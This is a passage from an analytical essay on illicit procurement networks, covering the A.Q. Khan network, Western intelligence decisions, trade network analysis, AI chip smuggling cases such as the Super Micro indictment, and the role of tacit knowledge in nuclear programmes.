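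The same firm came up again in July 1987, when US authorities arrested Arshed Pervez, a Pakistani who had tried to bribe a customs official for an export licence. He wanted maraging steel, the alloy for P2 rotors, and beryllium, a metal used in bombs. By then another law required the president to cut off aid to any government whose agents illegally sought such goods in the United States. Kenneth Adelman, who headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted Reagan to apply it and to exempt Pakistan only if it stopped the purchases and limited its enrichment. The State Department objected that this would weaken Reagan in talks with Moscow about Afghanistan, which were at a critical stage. A court convicted Pervez, but the aid continued.

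Other episodes are harder to classify. In August 1987 Michael Armacost, a senior State Department official, told Pakistan's ruler, General Zia, that Kahuta had reportedly enriched uranium to more than 90 per cent, a level suitable for weapons. Zia had promised Reagan to stay at 5 per cent. He laughed this off and said the Americans would have to accept his word. Someone, probably Adelman, wrote "Better than nothing" on a later plan for talks with Pakistan.

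Some journalists allege that the State Department went further and warned Pakistan before the arrest. Inam ul-Haq, a more important figure in Khan's network, slipped out of the United States at the last minute. Armacost later reminded Zia that American diplomats had alerted his government to an issue "that needed to be addressed urgently". The National Security Archive leaves open what those alerts contained.

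The administration had an argument for its decision, because British and Australian diplomats had suggested in 1986 that Pakistan might come to terms with Moscow over Afghanistan if American aid ended. Officials were also weighing the Afghan war against a Pakistani bomb, not yet against Khan's sales to others, and could not have known how much harm their decision would do. Khan's dealings with Iran began in 1987, but the IAEA did not publicly confirm an offer made that year until 2005, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The A.Q. Khan network*.

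### Iran and Iraq

Western services suspected by the early 1990s that Pakistan was helping Iran to build centrifuges. Albright and Hinderstein complain that governments did little about it, and they blame the United States for too often putting other priorities first. That explanation fits 1987 well but is less convincing for the following decade. Soviet troops had left Afghanistan by then, and Albright and Hinderstein cite no decision about Iran comparable to Reagan's in the Pervez case.

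The British experience suggests that the larger problem was connecting the evidence. British intelligence picked up occasional clues through the 1990s that Khan was discussing sales, but it did not conclude until early 2000 that they belonged to one international network. Some names had been recurring for years. Leybold-Heraeus (Gotthard Lerch's old employer) and its sister companies had been major suppliers to secret nuclear programmes in Iraq, Iran, South Africa and Pakistan. Friedrich Tinner had been suspected of supplying both Pakistan and Iraq. An analyst who followed only one of those countries could easily have missed the pattern. Khan's laboratory made the work harder by hiding orders for prohibited parts inside larger orders of junk, a tactic the journalist Mark Hibbs described in 2005.

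Intelligence collection failed when Khan approached Iraq in late 1990. He offered help with centrifuges and a bomb design just after Iraq had invaded Kuwait, when its weapons programmes were an obvious target for spies. The offer seems to have gone unnoticed until IAEA inspectors came across it in the mid-1990s. From then on, governments had evidence that Khan was willing to sell weapon designs, and Albright and Hinderstein list the offer among the clues that the United States and its allies failed to follow up.

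Iraq's procurement before 1991 shows that having a good source is not enough. Paul Henderson ran Matrix Churchill, a British firm that exported dual-use technology to Iraq, and secretly reported on Iraqi weapons programmes to MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. Yet *A Critical Look at Britain's Spy Machinery* (Davies, 2005) notes that the Gulf War discredited earlier optimistic assessments that Iraq's nuclear work was limited. Britain had collected some of the right information, so misjudgement was at least part of the problem.

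### Following the Libyan order

In April 2000 the Joint Intelligence Committee, which prepares agreed assessments for British ministers, had incomplete intelligence that someone was supplying enrichment equipment to a Middle Eastern customer, probably Libya, and evidence linking the trade to Khan. By September it knew that the network was preparing to mass-produce centrifuge parts. In March 2002 it reviewed all its intelligence and concluded that Khan was running the business through associates in Dubai and had his own production in Malaysia. By July it considered him central to every aspect of Libya's nuclear weapons programme, and the government feared that he would also supply warhead designs.

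Britain and the United States still held back because they wanted to learn how far the network extended and what its other customers were building. In January 2003 the committee grew particularly worried about Libya's progress, and the governments decided that waiting had become too dangerous. The seizure followed in October.

Officials were proud of this operation. In a February 2004 speech quoted in Kerr's *Pakistan Aided Iran With Centrifuge Technology* (2004), CIA director George Tenet said, "We tagged the proliferators." Lord Butler, a former head of the British civil service who reviewed the country's intelligence that year, called the uncovering of the network "a remarkable tribute" to the agencies, in a passage in The Independent's *Intelligence on Iraq's WMD* (2004). In these remarks, both men praised what the services had learned but said little about what Libya received in the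 meantime.

### Watching or acting

A service that watches a network can identify more of its members, but deliveries continue in the meantime. If it stops one delivery, it warns the network's other members.

In 2000 the intelligence services had good reason to watch the Khan network, because they knew only part of it and an early arrest would have warned the members they had not yet identified. By 2003 they had informants inside the network and knew about its banks and shipping companies. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that Libya would have needed another four or five years to assemble its plant, so waiting a year in 2001 was less dangerous than it would have been when the plant was nearly complete.

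But Libya received a nuclear weapon design in 2001 or 2002, according to the Arms Control Association. The services had already begun to follow the order by then. Their coverage was still incomplete after three years of watching, since they missed the Turkish parts on the ship they searched.

Watching the network also got in the way of ordinary law enforcement. Dawn reports that Atif Amin, a British customs investigator, found evidence in 2000 that the network was supplying Libya, but that MI6 took him off the case. British prosecutors eventually dropped their case against Peter Griffin, who said they had told his lawyers that the prosecution had no chance of winning. Nobody can know whether Amin would have done better. In the Matrix Churchill case, a prosecution instead exposed MI6's methods. When the firm's managers went on trial, the defence identified MI6's reports from Henderson and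 submitted them as evidence.

The decision to wait looks reasonable for centrifuge parts, because Libya never got the rotors and later handed over what it had. It looks much worse for the weapon design. By July 2002 the British government feared this kind of transfer, yet the network continued for another 15 months, and the design may already have been in Libya by then.

If Lubbers described it correctly, the choice in 1975 was different. An arrest then would have rested on weak evidence. Dutch prosecutors later charged Khan only over two letters in which he asked a former colleague for details of centrifuge parts, and in 1975 Veerman had not yet given his detailed account. The CIA could also hope that Khan would lead it to the rest of Pakistan's programme. But once he was home, protected by a government that wanted his designs, the CIA could watch him but not stop him, whereas in 2003 British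 and American officials could still divert a ship.

VPRO's *Rol Nederland bij ontwikkeling atoombom Midden-Oosten* reports that Khan returned to the Netherlands in 1992 against the government's wishes, and Stop Wapenhandel adds that the head of the BVD had approved at least one of his visits. If the Dutch still wanted to learn from him, it is hard to see what they gained that justified letting him leave again.

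### Hindsight and secrecy

Intelligence services did not know at the time, as we do now, which clues would matter. In 1985 American officials were right to worry about aluminium tubes for Pakistan. In June 2001 a seizure of Chinese aluminium tubes on their way to Iraq raised the same suspicion, but Butler found overwhelming evidence that these were for rockets. A government that acted on every suspicious order of tubes would have been wrong about Iraq. Davies suggests that British analysts overrated Iraq's weapons programmes before the 2003 invasion partly because they were compensating for having underrated its nuclear work before 1991.

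Secrecy also distorts the record. Butler judged the Khan network, Libya, Iran and North Korea all to be success stories to some extent. He admitted that this was partly inevitable, because he could discuss only cases that intelligence had helped to bring into the open. Davies points out that this made the Iraq failure look like an exception. Other successes stay hidden for years. Britain and the United States kept their campaign against Pakistan's purchases secret until the State Department released its telegrams. Tenet recalled, in a memoir quoted by RUSI, that the CIA had been "reluctant to make too big a deal" of the BBC China.

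Governments hide failures too. In July 1979 a secret Dutch report noted that Khan had had access to the 4-M, a newer centrifuge then under development. Stop Wapenhandel found that the version the government sent to parliament in 1980 left this out. In a January 2006 debate on the affair, the MP Farah Karimi complained that members had waited a year to see the reports, according to the Tweede Kamer record. Because both successes and failures are missing from the public record, nobody can work out from published cases how often watching a network succeeds.

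### When the goods can be copied

The intelligence services watching Libya's centrifuge order had an unusually large margin for error. If a service stops 95 per cent of a million parts, the buyer is left with about 50,000 parts and probably few complete machines.

Stopping 95 per cent of transfers achieves much less when the item is a file, because any one transfer that gets through contains everything. If each transfer has an independent 5 per cent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one has done so after *n* transfers is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which passes one half at the fourteenth transfer. A service that stops 99 per cent reaches the same point at the sixty-ninth. In practice the chances are not independent, because a service that does not know about a route will miss everything sent along it, as happened with the Turkish workshops. The first loss could therefore come much sooner.

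Stolen model weights would be this kind of good. The British committee had an incomplete picture in April 2000 and took almost two years to reach its full assessment in March 2002, whereas a one-terabyte file can cross a fast connection in a little over two hours. A service that suspects an imminent theft therefore has a strong reason to act at once, even if some of the accomplices escape. Acting early means acting on weaker evidence, so the service will make more mistakes, and some suspects, like the buyers of the Iraqi tubes, will turn out not to be doing what it suspected.

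Once a copy is beyond control, the case for watching rather than acting grows stronger again. Seizing one disk does not remove the others, and a quick arrest may only teach the remaining holders to hide better. By watching patiently, investigators can still learn who has the file, who is selling it and who has the computers to run it. Investigators were in roughly this position with Khan's digitised drawings after 2003, and they could not be sure they had found every copy.

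A provider that suspects an account of large-scale distillation can limit how many answers it gives that account but keep it open to see which other accounts behave the same way. The British and American services had no such way to slow Khan's deliveries without revealing that they were watching. But the customer still collects more training data each day the account stays open. And unless companies share what they see, they could miss a buyer who spreads the work across several providers, much as analysts in the 1990s missed a network that sold to several countries.

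## What trade data show about procurement networks and chip smuggling

Studying every country's trade together can reveal a supplier that serves several weapons programmes. Morstein and Perry (2000) took this approach to reported nuclear trade in *Commercial Nuclear Trading Networks as Indicators of Nuclear Weapons Intentions*, collecting more than 3,000 transactions among over 100 countries between 1985 and 1994. They wanted to know whether countries seeking nuclear weapons buy differently from those that only want electricity.

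Morstein and Perry took their data from an archive at the Monterey Institute in California, whose staff searched more than 300 publications for news of nuclear transfers. They coded each transfer by commodity, year, origin and destination, and noted whether the report described a completed deal, an attempt or a rumour. When goods went through middlemen, they counted each leg as a separate transaction. They treated every company as part of the country where it operated, so their maps don't show individual firms.

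### Who is central in a network

Network analysts have several ways to measure how central someone is. Degree is the number of direct partners. Betweenness is how often someone lies on the shortest route between two others, as a middleman does. Closeness depends on how few steps someone needs to reach everyone else. The measures can disagree, as in this invented network of seven firms, where each line is a trading relationship:

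```
A --- B
|   /   \
H        X --- Y
|   \   /
C --- D
```

H has four partners, more than any other firm, and X has three. But if the police close H, the remaining firms can still reach one another, since A can trade with C through B, X and D. If they close X, Y loses its only supplier. X therefore has a higher betweenness score than H, 5.5 against 3.5. It gets five points for lying on every route between Y and the five other firms, and half a point for lying on one of two equally short routes between B and D. Closeness is the same for both firms, because the distances from each to the other six add up to nine steps.

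Morstein and Perry make the same argument about countries. If a well-placed middleman drops out, part of the network may have no other route, whereas the busiest trader's partners may be able to replace it with routes they already have.

The researchers analysed trade in six kinds of goods over two five-year periods, which gave eleven networks because one of the twelve possible networks had too few transactions. Uranium fuel, which mostly goes to power stations, moved through what they call a spider web, with many crossing links and many countries that both bought and sold. Goods closer to use in a weapon tended to move through hub-and-spoke networks, in which most countries traded only with one or two central countries.

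| Goods | Period | Transactions | Countries | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural and low-enriched uranium | 1985–89 | 296 | 51 | Spider web |
| Natural and low-enriched uranium | 1990–94 | 429 | 82 | Spider web |
| Enrichment equipment and plants | 1985–89 | 42 | 14 | Hub and spoke |
| Enrichment equipment and plants | 1990–94 | 29 | 17 | Hub and spoke |
| Highly enriched uranium | 1985–89 | 14 | 11 | Hub and spoke |
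| Highly enriched uranium | 1990–94 | 57 | 15 | Hub and spoke |

In most of the hub-and-spoke networks the hub was a seller, but in the network for enrichment equipment it was a buyer, Iraq. Iraq had bought small quantities from many suppliers, so that no single purchase looked alarming and no single refusal could stop the programme. It also bought machine tools and laser alignment systems from different companies, because exporters could legally sell the machine tools as long as the lasers did not come with them. Morstein and Perry regard a buyer surrounded by suppliers as a warning of weapons ambitions. They found a similar signal in closeness. In eight of the eleven networks, the importers with the highest closeness scores were countries they counted as seeking nuclear weapons, including Iraq, Pakistan and Libya.

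Some of this result could come from the data rather than from differences in how countries buy. Journalists had more reason to write about a centrifuge part going to Iraq than about one going to Spain, so suspected countries would appear to have more suppliers. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq uncovered many old purchases. When a news report gave no date for a purchase, Morstein and Perry entered the year of the report, and they acknowledge that Iraq's central place in 1990–94 therefore reflects what it did in the 1980s. Hungary ranked as the closest exporter of uranium in 1985–89 because of one transaction with the Soviet Union, which was well connected.

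The networks' shapes also depend on how much trade there was. Connecting 17 countries takes at least 16 links, and the later enrichment network had only 29 transactions, some of them repeats between the same two countries. So few transactions leave little room for crossing links, whatever the network's members intend. Morstein and Perry found their pattern in countries that were already under suspicion and did not test it on a later decade, so they could not say how often an innocent importer's trade would look like Iraq's.

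The figures also can't show whether export controls worked. Supplier states tightened their rules on dual-use goods after the discoveries in Iraq, and reported transactions in enrichment equipment fell from 42 to 29. But some of the 29 predate the rule changes, and the count depends on what reporters noticed. The maps also missed much of what mattered most. For example, the map for enrichment equipment in 1985–89 does not include the United Arab Emirates, where the Khan network would later base its shipping.

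### Where the hub is

Montgomery (2005), in *Ringing in Proliferation*, also described nuclear and missile networks as stars, but with a supplier at the centre. He argued that Iran, North Korea and Libya lacked the tacit knowledge to build weapons quickly and had to rely on countries such as Pakistan that were one step ahead. He therefore concluded that the best way to break up such a network was to target the hub with a combination of diplomatic and economic rewards and credible threats. The paper is partly a reply to people who thought that only aggressive export controls or regime change could stop determined buyers linked by decentralised networks.

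The hub in Montgomery's account is a supplier, while in Morstein and Perry's it is a buyer, Iraq. When the buyer is the hub, closing a supplier achieves little because the buyer has chosen suppliers it can replace. Export officials also cannot remove the buyer, which is a government that wants a weapon. Stopping a supplier that alone has the necessary knowledge achieves much more, because all its customers lose something.

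Know-how in the Khan network centered on Khan himself, while shipments centered on Tahir's Dubai companies. *Technology, Materials, and Knowledge Transfer in Nuclear Proliferation Networks*, a policy paper, treats knowledge networks and logistical networks as separate types, each with its own strengths and weaknesses. Trade data are useful mainly for studying logistical networks.

A network's coordinators also need somewhere to work. Those who can use a state's embassies and aircraft can spread the work over many countries, including hostile ones. Without that help, they need a busy port, easy company registration and officials who ask few questions, and few places offer all three. This helps explain why so much of the Libyan order went through Dubai, even though this made the network easier to watch. Goods that Khan reportedly flew straight from Pakistan to Libya did not need such a place.

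### How quickly a network replaces its members

Police cannot use a map of past trade to predict what will happen after an arrest, because the remaining members of the network may find new partners. Arnold (2017), in *A Resilience Framework for Understanding Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks*, criticises export controls for overlooking this. He argues that governments react to new smuggling methods when they could anticipate them, and he uses three nuclear cases to examine what makes a network adaptable.

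How much an arrest achieves depends largely on how long the network needs to find a replacement. If a network loses members at a steady rate, then over time

average number out of action = removals per week × weeks needed to replace one

Similarly, a hospital that admits ten patients a day for three days each will fill thirty beds on average. The invented figures below show how differently two networks can respond.

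| Invented example | Interchangeable resellers | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 50 | 6 |
| Removals | 5 per week | 1 per year |
| Time to replace one | 1 day | 2 years |
| Average number out of action | 5 × 1/7 ≈ 0.7 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| Share of the network | 1.4 per cent | 33 per cent |

Removing 260 resellers a year barely affects the market, but removing one specialist a year keeps a third of the other network out of action. To have the same effect on the resellers, the authorities would need to remove about 117 a week. They could also try to slow replacement. If a new reseller needed a week to start instead of a day, the current rate of five removals a week would keep 10 per cent of the market closed.

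The calculation assumes that removals continue at the same rate, that replacements are as good as the people they replace, and that the specialists can cover for one another. The last assumption may overstate the network's resilience. If each of the six specialists makes a different essential part, losing one can stop the whole project, as the lack of rotors did in Libya.

### North Korea's trading partners in China

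With company records, researchers can study brokers more closely than Morstein and Perry could. Thompson (2017) examined North Korea's trade in *Risky Business*, a report for C4ADS, an American non-profit that uses public records to investigate illicit networks. About 85 per cent of North Korean trade was with China, and Thompson counted only 5,233 Chinese companies that traded with North Korea between 2013 and 2016. By comparison, 67,163 Chinese companies exported to South Korea in 2016 alone.

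A few firms accounted for a large part of this small market. The ten biggest Chinese importers bought just under 30 per cent of what North Korea sold to China in 2016, and one coal trader bought more than 9 per cent. Many of the 5,233 companies had the same owners, so the number of independent businesses was smaller. Thompson found seven leading firms loosely linked through directors, shareholders or contact details. Together they accounted for 5.6 per cent of China's exports to North Korea over the four years.

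He began with known sanctions cases and worked outwards, looking for companies that shared an address, phone number, email account or director with someone in those cases. He then compared the links with customs data. The clearest example was Dandong Hongxiang Industrial Development, a trading company on the North Korean border. It had done more than $500 million of business with North Korea over five years, much of it in ordinary commodities such as coal. According to US court documents, it also helped a North Korean bank under sanctions to pay foreign suppliers. The company and the bank kept matching ledgers so they could settle accounts without sending money across the border, and front companies then paid the suppliers. At least 22 companies moved nearly $75 million through the US financial system in this way, and the payments seemed to American banks to come from places such as Hong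 Kong, England or the Seychelles.

Thompson concludes that the system is centralised and therefore vulnerable. Dandong Hongxiang supports this, because dozens of front companies depended on one parent. But the figures on concentration mostly describe legal trade. A company ranks near the top by buying enormous quantities of coal, so a broker who sends a few boxes of electronic switches could be anywhere among the other 5,000. Thompson would reply that illegal business tends to hide inside large legal flows, as it did at Dandong Hongxiang. That is plausible, but we can't tell from one prominent case how many smaller brokers manage without such cover. Thompson also notes that he often lacked the financial records to confirm his suspicions, and that much trade with North Korea was lawful.

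His cases suggest that the people who run a network are harder to replace than its companies. New front companies often appeared after investigators exposed the old ones, but the same people kept running them. One Chinese shipping operator was linked to both a vessel that the US Navy stopped in 2011 on suspicion of carrying missile parts and the *Jie Shun*, which Egypt seized in August 2016 with 30,000 rocket-propelled grenades under its cargo of iron ore. In the earlier calculation, the companies were closer to the resellers and the operator was closer to a specialist. Sanctioning a company may therefore achieve little if its managers can still register another.

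Thompson's team did much of this work by hand. C4ADS later ran a pilot with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, another American non-profit, that used machine learning to screen public trade data for suspicious firms. Software can check far more companies than a human analyst can, but it will also flag innocent ones, so it works best in markets that are already small. If, for illustration, 50 of the 5,233 companies were procurement fronts, a program that caught 90 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the rest would produce 45 correct warnings and about 259 false ones. An investigator could work through those 304 firms. Among the 67,163 companies that exported to South Korea, the same error rate would produce more than 3,300 false warnings.

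### Estimating the number of smuggled chips

AI chips are the nearest current equivalent to centrifuge parts because they are physical goods that few companies can make and that buyers need in large numbers. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by the American company Nvidia. The United States requires a licence to send the most capable ones to China, but smugglers have evaded this requirement.

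*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have provided about 10 per cent of the AI training computing power China acquired that year, but CNAS considers anything from 1 to 40 per cent possible.

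CNAS estimated these numbers with a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each unknown quantity from a range the researchers consider plausible, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The spread of the totals is the estimate. CNAS modelled two routes into China. In the first, small shell companies buy modest quantities of chips from resellers in other countries and send them on. In the second, smugglers set up a real cloud-computing business abroad, order large quantities of chips directly from a manufacturer, and divert some of them. The researchers had to choose values for unknowns such as the number of these cloud businesses and the size of their orders, and based them on reported cases where they could.

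The estimated range is wide because this method multiplies uncertain numbers. If the number of front companies could be wrong by a factor of four and the average order by a factor of five (two more invented figures), their product could be wrong by a factor of twenty. Only better information about the companies and their orders, not more simulation runs, could narrow the range. CNAS acknowledges that its estimate extrapolates from known cases rather than adding up confirmed ones.

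Other evidence points to a similar scale. CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers who mentioned their stock claimed about 1,200 GPUs on average for complete servers and 400 for separate cards, which implied a total of around 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in December 2024. A Chinese start-up founder also guessed that there were more than 100,000 H100s in the country. These figures only weakly support the simulation. Several sellers may have advertised the same chips, some may never have had any, and the founder could have been repeating what others in the industry believed. The listings could also miss chips sold to large buyers, who don't need an online marketplace if they have a private supplier. CNAS itself calls the marketplace data patchy and probably unreliable.

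Individual transactions provide firmer evidence. One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 per chip. CNAS calculates that three cases reported in the press probably earned the smugglers about $140 million in profit, more than double what the US Bureau of Industry and Security spent in a year on enforcing export controls.

### The Super Micro case

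In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men over a scheme much larger than any of those orders. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes purchases by a company in Southeast Asia, identified only as Company-1, from an American server manufacturer that press reports identify as Super Micro Computer. The accused are Yih-Shyan Liaw, who co-founded the manufacturer and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker.

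Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China and told Company-1's executives what to order. The manufacturer shipped the servers, many of them assembled in the United States, to its own facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Meanwhile the defendants and Company-1 prepared false papers that named Company-1 as the final user, so that the manufacturer's compliance staff would approve the sales.

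Company-1 spent roughly $2.5 billion on the manufacturer's servers in 2024 and 2025, but the Justice Department does not say that all of them went to China. Its firmest figure is for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth did. At $50,000 per chip, the price in the order that CNAS cites, that would be about 10,000 chips in a few weeks, which matches CNAS's lowest estimate for all of 2024. The conversion is rough, because prices vary and newer chips cost more, but it suggests that the bottom of the CNAS range may be rather low.

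Company-1 also had to account for servers it no longer possessed. According to the indictment, the defendants filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas, which they used for the manufacturer's audit in August 2025 and later for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. An inspector who only counts boxes and reads labels could miss such a deception, but switching the machines on would have exposed it.

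Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that the scheme began around October 2023 and that Super Micro itself is not a defendant. Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) reports that Liaw denies the charges. The allegations about his role have not yet been tested at trial.

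On 8 December 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against another man, Shuwei Shao, for conspiring with Liaw and Chang. Prosecutors say Shao used his own companies to hide orders for the Singapore-based firm Megaspeed and for customers in China. They also say some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military. According to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), Liaw is awaiting trial, Shao and Chang are at large, and one of Shao's companies develops parts for Chinese missiles and radar. PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) describes Shao as an electronics executive.

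Other cases involve similar routes. On 1 October 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) announced the arrest of a California technology company's owner. Prosecutors say he sent servers through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024 with papers that named acceptable customers. Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026) reports that his company received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in about ten months. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes another case, in which the alleged route was through Thailand.

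Khan's associates used similar methods, relying on false end users and repacking goods in a trading hub. The chip networks may be easier to disrupt in one respect, because their goods come from so few manufacturers. A shell company that buys a few dozen cards from a reseller is easy to replace, but a customer that can order $2.5 billion worth of servers without raising enough suspicion to be stopped needs warehouses, credit, a plausible business and, if the indictment is right, allies inside the manufacturer. Shutting down one such customer should hurt the trade far more than shutting down many small buyers. But the first charges came about two and a half years after the alleged scheme began, and most of the servers had presumably gone by then.

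Prosecutions cannot show whether enforcement is reducing the trade overall. More cases could mean that investigators are getting better, that smuggling is growing, or both. Yearly estimates using the same method would help to separate these explanations, but CNAS's simulation covers only 2024, and its range is so wide that a second estimate might not clearly show even a doubling of the trade.

### What never appears in the data

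Customs records contain what traders declare, and smugglers told reporters that they labelled chips as tea or toys, according to CNAS. In the Super Micro case, the official figures could have included a legal export to Southeast Asia without indicating that the servers then went to China. The totals can still look odd, for example when a country imports far more servers than its data centres could hold. But an analyst would need to know how many machines those data centres contain, and trade statistics do not include that.

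Trade data, like court records, leave out the networks that nobody noticed. Albright, Brannan and Stricker point out in *Detecting and Disrupting Illicit Nuclear Trade after A.Q. Khan* that no one knows how many nuclear procurement operations exist. The known networks may be more centralised than most, because one careless coordinator with many contacts gives investigators more to follow than a dozen brokers who have never met. If so, the common finding that illicit networks have hubs could partly reflect which networks investigators are good at catching.

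A Chinese company that rents chips in a foreign data centre imports nothing, and neither does someone who buys a stolen login to an AI model or downloads a copy of its weights. Customs data are therefore of little use against the resale of model access. Thompson's method of linking companies may help more, because the sellers still need accounts, payment methods and contact details. A provider could look for accounts that share a card, phone number or internet address, much as he looked for companies that shared a director.

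## How far know-how limited what buyers could do

Libya and Iran bought centrifuge technology from the same network, but Libya achieved less despite ordering more. It wanted an entire plant, yet much of its equipment barely made it out of the packing crates, as Daniel Salisbury notes in his commentary for RUSI. Iran received drawings and samples in the late 1980s and went on to develop at least ten models of centrifuge.

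One explanation is that Libya lacked tacit knowledge, the skill gained by practice. If so, export controls may have mattered less than they seemed to, because some buyers could not have used what they bought. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT, also thinks that controls matter less than governments suppose, but his reason is that most determined states can build centrifuges without a supplier.

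### Skill that documents do not convey

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that tacit knowledge matters in weapons design in a 1995 article, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. Carrigan (2007) quotes their definitions in *Learning to build the bomb*. Explicit knowledge is information that people can put into words or symbols, and therefore store and copy in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people have not put into words and perhaps cannot. They mostly learn it by doing the work themselves or alongside someone who already knows how.

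MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that the world could, in a limited sense, uninvent nuclear weapons. If all design work stopped and the last designers retired without training successors, a later programme would have to rediscover much of what they knew, even if it had their documents. Part of the evidence came from designers' recollections. In The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi retold Edward Teller's story that his fellow physicist Eugene Wigner had warned him against joining the Los Alamos laboratory because the bomb would be so simple to design. The laboratory eventually employed thousands of people, many of them working on engineering problems that were harder than the physicists had expected.

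Iran's engineers had the materials and plenty of information, but they were similarly surprised when many of their centrifuges went out of balance and, in the words of the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, "turned to powder". Carrigan explains that the technicians had assembled the parts with bare hands, and a trace of sweat is enough to destroy a machine that spins 60,000 to 80,000 times a minute.

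This story is often told to show how much tacit knowledge matters, but it also shows how a competent team can make up for the lack of it. The Iranians found the cause themselves, losing a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks of work, by Carrigan's estimate. Once they had found it, the rule about gloves could be written in one line of a manual and copied as easily as a drawing. Skills that are hard to write down are a more lasting obstacle.

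Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found many such skills in biological weapons programmes. She interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists for *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which argues that a lack of specialised knowledge is the greatest barrier to making these weapons, because living organisms react unpredictably to handling. She adds that secrecy makes the problem worse, because scientists learn from one another by talking and working together, and the managers of a covert programme try to restrict both. The Khan network had the same difficulty. When Urs Tinner took each drawing back from the workers in Malaysia, he protected the secret but also kept them from learning what their parts had to do.

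### Libya, Iran and North Korea as buyers

Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, distinguishes between getting access to a technology, adopting it (putting it into production) and integrating it (changing existing systems to work with it). A smuggler can sell access, but adoption and integration depend on the buyer's engineers, industry and government. Montgomery notes that highly personal regimes seem to seek nuclear weapons more often than others but succeed less often. Khan complained that the Iranians and Libyans lacked infrastructure, trained people and technical know-how.

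The table below combines Montgomery's and Salisbury's accounts with what IAEA inspectors found in Libya.

| Buyer | What the network supplied | What the buyer achieved | What else affected the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | Some complete centrifuges, many parts, a workshop, weapon design documents | No working plant | The P2 rotors never arrived; Libya gave up the programme in 2003 |
| Iran | Drawings, samples and used centrifuges | At least four generations of centrifuge | Its own illicit purchases abroad; sabotage |
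| North Korea | About two dozen centrifuges and measuring equipment | Parts made at home, probably by 2009; about 2,000 machines apparently running a year later | An existing weapons programme, which tested a plutonium bomb in 2006 |

Libya is only partial evidence that a lack of know-how limited buyers. Its P2 centrifuges had no rotors, so no engineer could have run them, and the programme ended before anyone could see what the Libyans would have done with them. Montgomery also suggests that Libya's leaders may have wanted the programme partly as a bargaining chip, which would explain why some equipment stayed in crates. Earlier events are better evidence of weak capacity. In 1984 a senior Libyan official judged centrifuges too demanding for the country, and six years after the first 20 complete machines arrived, Libya still had no plant.

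Iran also succeeded slowly. According to Montgomery, the Iranians could not test a centrifuge based on a new design until 2009, more than twenty years after their first deal with Khan. But they did have people who could learn from samples. Carrigan describes a good education system and many scientists sent abroad for training, mostly to Russia, where reactor sites had trained hundreds of Iranians by 2003.

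Carrigan found that almost every successful programme sent its own scientists abroad early on, brought them home, and almost never recruited foreigners for significant work. South Africa, for example, had five laboratory heads who had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. It also secretly hired American reactor staff, which fits Carrigan's account only if their work was not central to the weapons. Whether states train their own scientists abroad or recruit foreign ones matters for enforcement. In the 1990s the United States paid former Soviet weapons scientists to stay at home, and the mass departure it feared never happened, but Carrigan points out that almost nobody was checking who came to Russia to learn.

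### Kemp's case against relying on supply controls

*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that nearly all states could make the basic gas centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that export controls could cover. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says he studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He concluded that technology stopped being a barrier during the 1970s and 1980s. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) quotes his finding that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". He thinks governments should give more attention to why states want the bomb, such as threats from their neighbours or a wish for status.

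Kemp accepts that a state still needs the know-how to run a research and development programme, and he names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as states whose own institutions held them back. Montgomery would agree about Libya. They differ over how many future buyers will resemble Libya, and Kemp expects only a small subset to do so.

His figures cannot settle that. *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, a summary by Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, reports that 13 of the 20 states that built enrichment facilities did so without outside help. But that count leaves out any states that tried and gave up early, and it includes countries such as Italy and Sweden, whose engineers had advantages that Libya's did not. Kemp's point about minimal resources partly answers the second objection, since it depends on how few people and tools the programmes used rather than on how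 rich the countries were.

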